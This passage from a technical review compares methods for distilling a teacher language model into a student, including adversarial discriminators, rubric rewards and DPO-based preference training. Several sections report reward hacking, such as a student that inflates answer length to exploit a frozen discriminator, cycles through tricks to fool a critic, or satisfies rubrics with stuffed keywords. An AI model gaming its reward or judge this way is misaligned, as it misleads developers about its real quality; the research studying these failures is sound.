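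The more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with one well-chosen teacher. On WritingBench, fixed Qwen-Plus references gave 87.02, almost the same as the adaptive schedule's 87.23, although the two runs used different training data. The schedule may do little more than avoid comparing the student with references it can't beat. With 3,000 prompts and about 400 batches of 32, each prompt came up only about four times, so even a student that won every comparison would seldom have reached the fifth reference. The schedule still has a practical advantage, since the developer doesn't have to know in advance which teacher is the right one.

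### Should the reference follow the student?

The ladder uses only answers written before training, but the set of references can also include the student's own new answers. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps a ranked list of earlier answers for each prompt and has the judge place every new rollout on the list. The judge then ranks any rollouts that land in the same place, so that all eight rollouts in a group get different rewards. A rollout that beats everything on the list can become its new top entry.

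The list began with four answers per prompt from an existing dataset. By the end of training, 82% of the entries in its highest tenth were student answers that had beaten the top entry, so the student had surpassed most of the original references. Updating the list throughout training gave an average of 57.27 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.01 when the developers froze it after the first pass through the data.

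The result reversed when the list began with the student's own answers, with the frozen version scoring 56.54 and the updated one 55.34. *RankBuffer* suggests that the student's early answers can make a useful fixed reference, which agrees with the 86.80 that Lei and colleagues found. But the reversal suggests that differences of this size may depend on details of the run. A frozen list is less harmful here than a frozen teacher would be elsewhere, because rollouts that all beat every answer on the list are still ranked against one another.

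*RRC* argues for keeping the reference answers fixed. It uses stored answers from a frozen reference model and notes that if they came from the current student instead, an answer's reward could fall simply because the answers it was compared with had improved.

This argument is weaker for GRPO than it looks. A stronger opponent lowers the rewards of the whole group, but GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway. The stronger opponent then only changes which rollouts stand out, which is partly the purpose of moving the reference. The experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it changed the type of reward, the number of references and their source all at once. The probability-based method that *RRC* beat used one reference, the current student's most likely answer, while *RRC*'s own method used eight frozen ones.

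Using several references gives some protection against a bad choice of teacher. In the worked example, adding a second verdict against another teacher at 1 cuts the share of groups without a signal from 12% to 5%. If the second teacher is at 5, the share falls only to 11%, so the extra verdict adds little, but the first teacher still provides a signal. *RRC* found steady gains up to about 8 or 16 references per prompt, but with 256 the results levelled off or declined slightly. The paper's guess is that so many answers from one model largely repeat each other.

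Some developers have dropped the outside reference. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning, ranks each group's rollouts against one another in a tournament, and *ArenaFlow* (2026) adopts the same kind of tournament. The tournament's only reference is an answer the student writes by always choosing the most probable next token. This answer sets the initial order of the rollouts. It can never be much weaker than the student, but it can't introduce anything the student doesn't already write.

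### When the student cannot win

If a student keeps losing to a much stronger teacher, a developer can give it more of the teacher's guidance, but *Residual Advantage* (2026) found that this can backfire. Its students learned to solve problems with checkable answers. Pushing them towards the teacher's most probable next token slightly helped a student that only imitated the teacher, but lowered the scores of both students that also received a checker's reward. The paper conjectures that the extra guidance reduced exploration.

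Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, also found that imitation can be harmful when the gap between teacher and student is large. They trained students with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters to imitate a teacher with 27 billion. On text and video benchmarks outside the training material, the smallest student lost 2.5 points on average and the largest lost 0.3. This evidence applies only loosely to comparisons, because an imitating student has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, which it may lack the capacity to do, while a student in a comparison only has to write something the judge prefers.

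Their alternative is more relevant to the problem of saturation. If fewer than half of the student's rollouts on a question are correct, the student gets a second version of the question that includes a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one of its own, in random order and without labels. The student then writes a new group of answers and receives the usual correctness reward. With this help, it is more likely to get some answers right, so the rewards differ again. The smallest student gained 6.8 points on the benchmarks where imitation had lowered its score by 2.5.

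A developer couldn't use this unchanged for essays, because a student that sees the teacher's library essay could copy it and tie with it. The developer would need to show the student a different essay from the one used as the reference, or only a summary of the reference essay's main points.

Another option is to keep the same teacher and change the judge's criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training the student and revising the criteria, switching to revision when the rewards stop separating the rollouts. The average stretch of student training before a switch fell from 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second, which suggests that as the student improved, each new set of criteria stopped separating its rollouts sooner.

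A teacher that is worse than the student can still be useful if the student learns from something other than the teacher's answers. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) overtrained a copy of the student until its performance degraded. They then used the degraded copy's probabilities to build a reward for each token, and the student's mathematics improved. This works because the changes in those probabilities during training still hold information about which tokens led to correct answers. A judge comparing finished essays has no access to that information, and the student would win every comparison against such a teacher.

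## What changes when the judge is trained to tell the student's answers from the teacher's?

The judges described so far decide which of two answers is better. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which replaces the judge with a discriminator, a model trained alongside the student to recognise which of two answers the teacher wrote. The student gets a high reward when the discriminator scores its answer as typical of the teacher, and no part of the training measures whether the answer is good.

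### How the two models train each other

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score, D. For each prompt it receives the teacher's stored answer t and a rollout y from the student, and training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss

loss = −log sigmoid(D(t) − D(y)).

Developers use the same loss to fit a reward model to human choices, but here the teacher's answer automatically counts as the winner. If the teacher's library essay scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If the student's essay scores 3 instead, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes its score down, even if it is the better essay.

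The student's reward is only D(y), the discriminator's score for the student's essay. Subtracting D(t), the score for the teacher's essay, would make no difference because GRPO would cancel it. So the teacher's essay affects the student only through its effect on the discriminator.

Training begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data, in which the student undergoes supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. For two more passes, updates alternate between the student and the discriminator. The student writes eight rollouts per prompt, and GRPO updates it using the discriminator's scores. The discriminator then trains on eight pairs, each containing one rollout and the teacher's answer.

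The method works best when neither the student nor the discriminator is far ahead of the other. On the test described below, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without the student's warm-up, and 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up. The last score is slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning on the teacher's answers alone. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator.

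### What the score measures

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the teacher writes answer y and q(y) the probability that the student does. Take any two answers, a and b. With probability p(a)q(b), the teacher writes a and the student writes b, so a counts as the winner. With probability p(b)q(a), they write them the other way round and b wins. The loss is lowest when the discriminator's predicted chance of a winning equals a's actual share of the wins:

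sigmoid(D(a) − D(b)) = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)].

Solving for the difference gives

D(a) − D(b) = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)),

and one score satisfies this for every pair of answers at once:

D*(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c.

The constant c depends only on the prompt, so GRPO removes it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a finite set of answers that both models could write.

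Suppose 80% of the teacher's library essays discuss money. The table shows how the ideal scores change with the share of the student's library essays that discuss money, with c set to 0.

| Student's essays that discuss money | Score if the essay discusses money | Score if it doesn't | Student's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | −1.39 | −0.83 |
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
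| 95% | −0.17 | 1.39 | −0.09 |

At first the reward strongly favours essays that discuss money. This preference fades as the student approaches the teacher's rate of 80%, disappears when the rates match, and reverses beyond that. If every good essay on the library should discuss money, a student that discusses it in 95% of its essays is rewarded for doing so less often, which makes its essays worse.

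The last column has a general meaning. The student's average reward under the ideal discriminator is

E_q[log(p(y)/q(y))] = −KL(q ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p) is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

One step still needs checking. A policy gradient treats each reward as a fixed number, but here the reward contains q, which changes with the student. Differentiating the whole expression gives

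∇(−KL) = Σ ∇q(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) − Σ ∇q(y).

The first sum is the policy gradient. The second is zero because it is the gradient of the student's total probability, which always equals 1. Each small update therefore reduces the reverse KL divergence, provided that the discriminator has adapted to the current student. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of each prompt's step but not its direction. The updates stop when q equals p, so a perfect run would end at the teacher's level.

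On-policy distillation with token probabilities has the same objective, but it takes log p directly from the teacher. GAD estimates the ratio from text, so it also works with teachers that return only text.

When a student is too small to match the teacher's whole distribution, the training objective affects which parts it matches. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student tends to spread its probability thinly over many kinds of answer. The reverse divergence penalises answers that the teacher would rarely write, so the student can concentrate on a few kinds that it can manage. Ye and colleagues reproduced this contrast with a toy teacher whose distribution had several peaks and a student whose distribution could have only one.

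An answer can closely resemble what a strong teacher would write and still be wrong. Hong and colleagues measured the probability a teacher model assigned to each of 3,120 answers to competition mathematics problems. When they compared correct answers with incorrect ones, the correct answer had the higher probability only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This isn't a direct test of GAD, because the discriminator's ideal score also depends on the probability the student assigns to the answer.

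### The experiment with GPT-5-Chat

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They trained five students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then marked both answers out of 10. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. These are the results on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7:

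| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student, and also did so on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse than before.

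The largest student's lead over the teacher, 52.1 to 51.7, is small. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8 out of 10, those scores correspond to marks of about 8.7 and 8.6. The same student scored 50.0 before any training, so it started only 1.7 points behind the teacher.

The choice of checkpoint also favoured the students. Ye and colleagues trained each student for about 2,400 steps, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. Taking the best of many noisy scores raises the result, and the teacher's score was not selected this way. The comparison with fine-tuning is fairer, because checkpoints for both methods were chosen the same way.

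Another reason for doubt is that, by the derivation, a student that matched the teacher exactly would score 51.7, so matching can't explain the extra 0.4. The trained student's answers were also longer, averaging 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's and 322 for its own before training. If the judge favours long answers, a problem discussed in a later section, that might explain all of the extra 0.4.

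Human raters compared three of the GAD-trained students with their untrained and fine-tuned versions. The GAD versions won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in nearly every match-up. This is better evidence of improvement than the GPT-4o scores, but the raters didn't compare any student with the teacher, so the only evidence of parity with GPT-5-Chat is GPT-4o's scores.

When Ma and colleagues retrained GAD and used other judges, its lead over fine-tuning varied widely. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD scored 45.1 and fine-tuning 43.2 with a Gemma judge, but with a recent Qwen judge the scores were 42.6 and 42.5. For a Llama student, GAD's lead ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 points.

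### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

Ye and colleagues also tested a fixed discriminator. They fine-tuned the student for one pass through the data, trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's answers, then froze it and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps the student was reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. The normal version, in which the discriminator kept learning, ran for thousands of steps without a comparable collapse.

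The table of library essays shows why freezing the discriminator is dangerous. If it stops learning when 20% of the student's essays discuss money, those essays permanently keep a lead of 2.77 points. The student then does best by discussing money every time, even though the teacher does so only 80% of the time. More generally, the student does best by always writing the answer with the highest ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's probability at the time of freezing. A learned score only approximates that ratio, and it is least reliable for answers that neither model had written when the discriminator was trained.

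It's less clear why the student exploited length. A fine-tuned Qwen student of 7 billion parameters averaged 320 tokens per answer, barely fewer than the teacher, so length did little to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. Perhaps the discriminator had learned to give higher scores for some feature that longer answers contain more of, such as extra detail. Whatever the cause, a discriminator that continues to train soon receives the long answers as examples of the student's work and lowers their score.

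The fixed judges in earlier sections are also frozen, but they may not fail as quickly, because they learned from preferences about quality and from many models' text rather than from one student's differences from one teacher. The warning applies most directly to anyone who trains a small reward model on pairs that label the teacher's answer good and the student's bad, and then never updates it.

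### Keeping the student's old answers

A discriminator that trains only on the current student's answers can forget how to detect earlier faults. Suppose the student invents figures for the library's budget, learns to avoid this, and starts refusing to give an opinion instead. The discriminator now trains on refusals and may eventually stop penalising invented figures, so they can return. Ma and colleagues identify this changing reward as GAD's main weakness.

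Their remedy, persistent negatives, draws half of each batch of discriminator comparisons from a pool of the 4,096 most recent ones. Each old student answer stays paired with its prompt and the teacher's answer. The pooled comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator trains no more than before. GRPO still updates the student only on new rollouts.

If h(y) is the probability of answer y in the pool, the ideal score becomes log(p/(½q + ½h)) plus a constant. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time, the current student 20% and recent students 50%. Using the pool reduces that kind's lead in score over the other kind from 2.77 to 2.01, so a sudden change in the student causes a smaller swing in the reward.

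Even when the student matches the teacher, the score rewards whatever recent versions of the student wrote too rarely, so the student can overshoot and write it more often than the teacher does. The pool of student answers covers only about 16 training steps, which should keep the overshoot small.

In tests with two students and three judges, persistent negatives raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. Scores were higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these share prompts and trained models, so they aren't 24 separate confirmations. In one pair of runs, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers fell from six to one.

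In theory, GAD settles when the student matches the teacher and no discriminator can be right more than half the time. In the same measurements, the discriminator's accuracy averaged 89% over the GAD run and 90% with persistent negatives, so although the students improved, their answers remained easy to tell from the teacher's.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, found stronger evidence of forgetting in a related method. Their critic reasons in words before it picks the expert's answer from a pair, and it may declare a tie. Half of its training examples come from a store of all the student's past answers. When they removed the store, the student cycled through tricks that fooled the critic. The critic's rewards began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and it ended up calling everything a tie. The student's accuracy in mathematics was 35.4%, compared with 41.3%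 for the full method.

The full method also raised a 7-billion-parameter student's win rate against published human poems, as judged by GPT-5, from 5.9% with fine-tuning to 25.0%. Its rewards on poetry oscillated even with the store of old answers, so the store doesn't fully stabilise this kind of training on tasks where taste matters.

### When the rollouts all score alike

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different fault. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO needs differences in score among the student's own rollouts. The paper proves that, for any given average rollout score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the rollouts score the same.

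The ideal score in the derivation above varies from answer to answer because the derivation averages over everything the teacher might write, so answers the teacher writes often get higher scores. GAD, however, stores only one teacher answer per prompt. If the discriminator learned from that prompt alone, it would do best by scoring the teacher's essay high and all eight rollouts equally low. Useful differences between the rollouts' scores have to come from patterns it has learned on other prompts.

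In a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of groups had a spread of scores below 15% of the overall spread at that step. In these groups, GRPO magnifies noise in the discriminator's scores. Cui and colleagues add a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's scores towards an evenly graded, bell-shaped spread, then stretch the larger differences before computing advantages. With these changes, fewer than 2% of groups had such a narrow spread, and in all of those the eight answers were identical.

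They report consistent gains over GAD. But forcing the discriminator to spread out its scores doesn't guarantee that the differences are informative. If eight essays resemble the teacher's equally well, the discriminator must still rank them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to GAD's long training time. In *SODA*, they put it at about 40 hours for a 7-billion-parameter student, compared with about 4 for their own method. Their method drops the discriminator and trains on preference pairs, the subject of the next section.

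### From resemblance back to quality

None of these repairs changes what the discriminator measures. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert text as good and all student text as bad leads a discriminator to pick up style instead of sound reasoning. They instead label a student's solution as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and label expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad, so that style no longer gives away the label. This method requires final answers that can be checked for agreement, so it doesn't work for tasks like writing an essay about a library.

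Hong and colleagues replace the discriminator with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Their method, ROPD, works as follows:

1. The teacher writes four answers to the prompt, and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher model reads all twelve and writes 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. It looks for merits that the teacher's answers share and the student's lack.
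3. The same model checks each rollout against the criteria without seeing the teacher's answers or knowing who wrote the rollout.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the rollout meets.

For the library essay, the criteria might be that it estimates the savings (weight 5), considers who the closure would hurt (4) and reaches a clear recommendation (3). An essay that meets the first two earns 9 of 12 points, or 0.75. The instructions forbid criteria that reward the teacher's wording, style or particular method, so the teacher's answers serve as evidence of what a good answer contains.

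Hong and colleagues compared the methods on a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters and GPT-5.2 as the teacher. These are the results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.2% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 60.8% |
| Teacher's overall mark for each answer | 62.5% |
| ROPD, with one teacher's answer instead of four | 47.1% |
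| ROPD | 65.0% |

The student started far below the teacher, so Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could easily tell their answers apart and gave the rollouts nearly uniform scores. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the scores.

The main reason for ROPD's lead over GAD is probably that GPT-5.2 judged the quality of every ROPD rollout, while GAD used GPT-5.2 only as a source of text to imitate. Most of the lead doesn't come from comparing the teacher's answers with the student's, since a rubric written without seeing any answers gained 36.6 points and the full method added only 4.2 more.

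The strangest result is that using one teacher's answer works far worse than using none. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that criteria drawn from a single solution include incidental details of its method and penalise students who use another valid method. If so, any judge that compares rollouts with one stored reference carries the same risk, although the risk should be smaller if the judge is free to prefer a different approach.

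Mathematics favors ROPD because the rubric can include a heavily weighted check of the final answer. On HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions, ROPD raised the student's score from 83.3 to 84.9, while training on the teacher's overall mark raised it to 84.5 and GAD raised it to 83.6. The methods rank in the same order as in mathematics, but the differences are small. Hong and colleagues found that under 2% of rollouts, mostly early in training, satisfied a rubric through formatting tricks or stuffed keywords without being substantively correct. Their rubrics limited this by checking the final answer, but an essay has no final answer to check.

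ROPD also needs the teacher throughout training, to write new criteria and check every rollout, at an estimated $1,500 for a full run. GAD needs only the teacher's stored answers, so a developer can keep using it after losing access to the teacher.

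## What happens when teacher and student answers are turned into preference pairs?

SODA, the faster alternative to GAD, fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers and then trains it on a fixed set of preference pairs in which the teacher's answer always wins. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. Labelling pairs this way needs no judge, but the label is wrong whenever the student wrote the better answer. In Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues), a judge rates the answers first, and either the teacher's or the student's can win.

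### The DPO loss

Both methods train the student with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It has the same goal as the standard two-step method, which is to maximise a reward r minus a penalty of strength β for straying from a reference policy π_ref, usually the starting model. The best policy for that goal has a known form:

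π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Under Bradley-Terry only the difference between two rewards matters, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and train the policy π directly on a winner w and a loser l:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ).

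Before training, π equals π_ref, so the difference in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the winning library essay by 10 and lowers the loser's by 10. (For an essay of 500 tokens, a rise of 10 makes each token about 2% more likely.) The difference is now 2 and the loss is 0.13. The pair's influence on the next update is proportional to sigmoid(−difference), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs the student still ranks wrongly.

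The loss depends only on the gap, so it would also be 0.13 if both essays became less likely, with the winner's log-probability falling by 10 and the loser's by 30.

### Direct Nash Optimization

DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can't represent a judge whose preferences run in a circle. Rosset and colleagues start from a different reward, an answer's expected win rate against the answers of the current student π_t:

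r_t(y) = E[ P(y beats y′) ], with y′ written by π_t.

The ideal next student is π_t(y) exp(r_t(y)/η) / Z_t, where η controls how far it may move from the old student, π_t. It maximises its win rate against π_t minus η times its KL divergence from π_t. The old student scores exactly one half on this objective, because its win rate against itself is one half and its KL divergence from itself is zero. The new student must therefore score at least one half, and because the KL penalty is never negative, it beats the old student at least half the time.

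Suppose each answer comes from one of the successive students, picked at random. If the updates are exact, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For example, if there are three kinds of essay, and the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, the equilibrium is to write each kind a third of the time. This result doesn't guarantee that the student will catch up with a teacher, whose answers are optional extra data in the theory.

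The practical version is much simpler:

1. The student writes five answers to each prompt, and the teacher's stored answer makes a sixth.
2. The judge reads all six together and rates each from 0 to 6 for qualities such as relevance, correctness and concision.
3. Any answer rated 5 or 6 can win, and it forms a pair with every answer rated at least 2 points lower. A gap of 1 point is enough if the winner is the student's.
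4. The DPO loss trains the student on these pairs, with the student from the start of the round as π_ref. The new student then repeats the process on fresh prompts, and a sample of earlier pairs joins the new ones so that it doesn't relapse.

The required gap compensates for DPO treating every label as certain, which amounts to a target of 1 for each pair. In the theory, the target is the sigmoid of the difference between two win rates, which can't exceed sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.73. Rosset and colleagues argue that rescaling the reward and keeping only large gaps brings the two targets closer together. When they ran DPO for one pass on an existing dataset, training on the 42,000 pairs with a clear gap gave a win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000. That supports filtering, though a gap in ratings only roughly approximates a gap in win rates.

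### Three rules for the teacher's answer

Suppose the judge gives the teacher's library essay a 5 and the student's five essays 6, 3, 3, 2 and 2. A developer who always marks the teacher's essay as better gets five pairs, one of which trains the student away from its best essay. If the teacher's essay wins only when the judge rates it clearly higher, four pairs remain and the student's best essay is never used. If the student's best essay can win too, there are nine pairs, made up of those four plus five in which it beats the teacher's essay and the student's other four.

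The first rule comes from SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN takes its winners from a fine-tuning dataset and its losers from the student's own answers in the previous round. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further fine-tuning on the same kind of data stopped helping or made the model worse. So the rule can work well while the student is clearly behind. Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the student's answers match the distribution of the data, which is also where GAD would settle.

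Rosset and colleagues compared the three rules on a 7-billion-parameter student, with GPT-4-Turbo as teacher, judge and opponent:

| Rule | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| Teacher always better | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| Teacher only when rated better | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Either can win | 22.6% | 25.0% |

Using a judge at all accounts for most of the difference in length-controlled win rate. Allowing the judge to prefer the student's answer to the teacher's adds only 1 point to that rate, but nearly 6 points to the raw win rate.

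The first rule does worse because it always marks the teacher's answer as better, even when the judge wouldn't rate it clearly higher. In the last round under the second rule, the judge rated the teacher's answer clearly higher in only 9,900 pairs. The first rule would have produced about 100,000 pairs from the same number of prompts, so the judge would have confirmed about a tenth of its labels.

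(The headline rise from 7% to 33% comes from a longer run with about ten times as many prompts, and its starting figure is a raw win rate. The length-controlled rise was from 10.8% to 33.1%.)

### An independent re-implementation

Those results come from one starting model and one proprietary judge. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the method from its description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They ran the experiments in 2024 on the roughly 64,000 prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset, using a third in each of three rounds.

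GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the six candidates, served as one of two opponents on AlpacaEval 2.0, and judged the final comparisons. The other opponent was GPT-4-0613, an older model.

| Student | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% |
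| Llama, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% |
| Mistral, before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| Mistral, round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% |
| Mistral, round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% |
| Mistral, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% |

Ordinary DPO on the answers already in UltraFeedback scored 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral against GPT-4o on the length-controlled measure. The new method scored well above both, but many of the dataset's answers came from older and weaker models, so better data probably explains part of the lead.

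The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama also scored above the 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 41.4%. Tsai and colleagues are cautious about this result. Another training method had already put a small Llama above a larger version on AlpacaEval, so such a result may reflect the benchmark as much as the method.

Each figure comes from a single training run. Win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points between the two learning rates tested, so a re-run with slightly different settings could change these figures noticeably. More seriously, only GPT-4o scored the results, and a judge may favour students trained on its own answers and ratings, a problem called preference leakage. I believe the students improved, since the gains are large and appear in both model families, but I wouldn't put much weight on their exact size.

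Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open-weight model from the student's family. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the Llama student reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, or 62% of its original gain. With Mistral Large, the Mistral student reached 16.3%, or 82% of its original gain. The Llama student's raw win rate hardly changed (47.5% compared with 48.3%).

A developer can therefore do the rating without a proprietary model. The experiment doesn't show that the whole method works without one, because the researchers didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. GPT-4o was also the final judge, so the missing 38% for Llama could be because GPT-4o rates more accurately or because its ratings trained the student to write answers that GPT-4o favors.

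A full run with GPT-4o took about 126,000 calls to the model and 35 to 45 hours on four processors.

### Which parts made the difference?

Tsai and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or changing them one at a time for the Llama student. They compared the results with a run of the full method that is separate from the main run above.

| Version | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4-0613 |
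|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, either can win | 43.9% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 66.2% |
| Teacher always better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 66.8% |
| Teacher only when rated better | 38.0% | 38.6% | 60.5% |

In the length-controlled column, the three rules rank in the same order as in Rosset and colleagues' results. The scores also suggest that a teacher's answer adds about 7 points when a judge decides how to use it, and nothing when it is automatically marked as preferred.

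In the raw win rates, however, removing the teacher lowers the result by less than 1 point against GPT-4o and raises it by 2 points against the older model. Always marking the teacher's answer as better does as well as the full method or slightly better, whereas in the original study the full method beat that rule by almost 9 raw points. The benefit in the new study therefore depends on whether the length adjustment is right, and the full method's answers were the longest in the comparison.

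Variation between runs is another reason for caution. The main run and this comparison run used the same method, but their raw win rates against GPT-4o were 48.3% and 41.8%. In a third set of runs, which used separate training scripts and capped the number of updates, the method with the usual 2-point gap scored 37.7% on the length-controlled measure, compared with 43.9% in this comparison run. That 6.2-point difference is nearly as large as the drop that removing the teacher appeared to cause.

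Dropping the earlier pairs from each new round also seemed to hurt the student. Against GPT-4o, it scored 9.9 length-controlled points and 3.5 raw points lower than in a matching run that started from the same fine-tuned model. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a student may return to its old mistakes if it never sees them again, though they didn't check its answers for them.

Other choices mattered little. Sampling one, three, five or seven student answers gave length-controlled win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%, even though the number of pairs ranged from 6,733 to 68,819. Varying the required gap from 1 to 5 points gave win rates between 36.6% and 39.0%, and the strictest setting left only 1,815 pairs. The restrictive rule therefore probably did not do worse merely because it produced fewer pairs.

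### Overtaking the teacher's rating

As training went on, GPT-4o rated the Llama student's answers higher and the teacher's lower:

| Start of round | Teacher's average rating | Student's average rating | Pairs the teacher won | Pairs the student won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 3.28 | 25,093 | 2,373 |
| 2 | 4.42 | 4.43 | 12,852 | 11,342 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 4.52 | 6,057 | 7,602 |

The last two columns count only pairs of one teacher answer and one student answer. By the third round, always marking the teacher's answer as better would have mislabelled thousands of these pairs.

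The student's ratings in the last row are higher than GPT-4o's, but the direct comparison doesn't show that it surpassed GPT-4o. After the third round of training, the student won 388 of the 805 AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied 1. Its raw win rate was 48.3% with a standard error of 1.8 points, which is indistinguishable from a draw. The ratings are from before the third round, so the student had received more training when it drew with GPT-4o than when it got the higher ratings.

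Several features of the procedure help explain the mismatch. The teacher wrote its answers before training began, so its falling ratings can't mean it got worse. Each round used different prompts, which may have been harder. The judge read all six answers side by side, so better student essays may have made the teacher's look weaker. The judge also always read the teacher's answer last. The pair counts are also biased towards the student, because it needed a lead of only 1 point to beat the teacher, while the teacher needed 2.

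The Mistral student's average rating rose from 3.48 to 4.13 but never reached the teacher's, which fell from 5.03 to 4.66.

### When the label gives away the author

Always marking the teacher's answer as better would have a second weakness even if every label were right. The student can lower the loss by learning whatever distinguishes the teacher's writing from its own, as GAD's discriminator can.

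*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in safety training. Models of about 7 billion parameters were trained on 10,000 prompts, with GPT-4o's answers as winners and each model's own answers as losers. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate winners from losers. The models did about as well on general benchmarks as those trained on other pairs. But prompts designed to extract harmful answers succeeded far more often on them than on models trained on pairs of their own answers, ranked for safety by a separate reward model.

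A quick drop in the loss is a problem because, under the DPO formula, a pair whose loss is near zero has almost no influence on the weights. Once a difference in style has pushed the loss that low, the student learns little more from the pair about what made the answer safe. Wang and colleagues got better results when a reward model picked winners and losers from a pool of several models' answers, but using only the student's answers worked better still.

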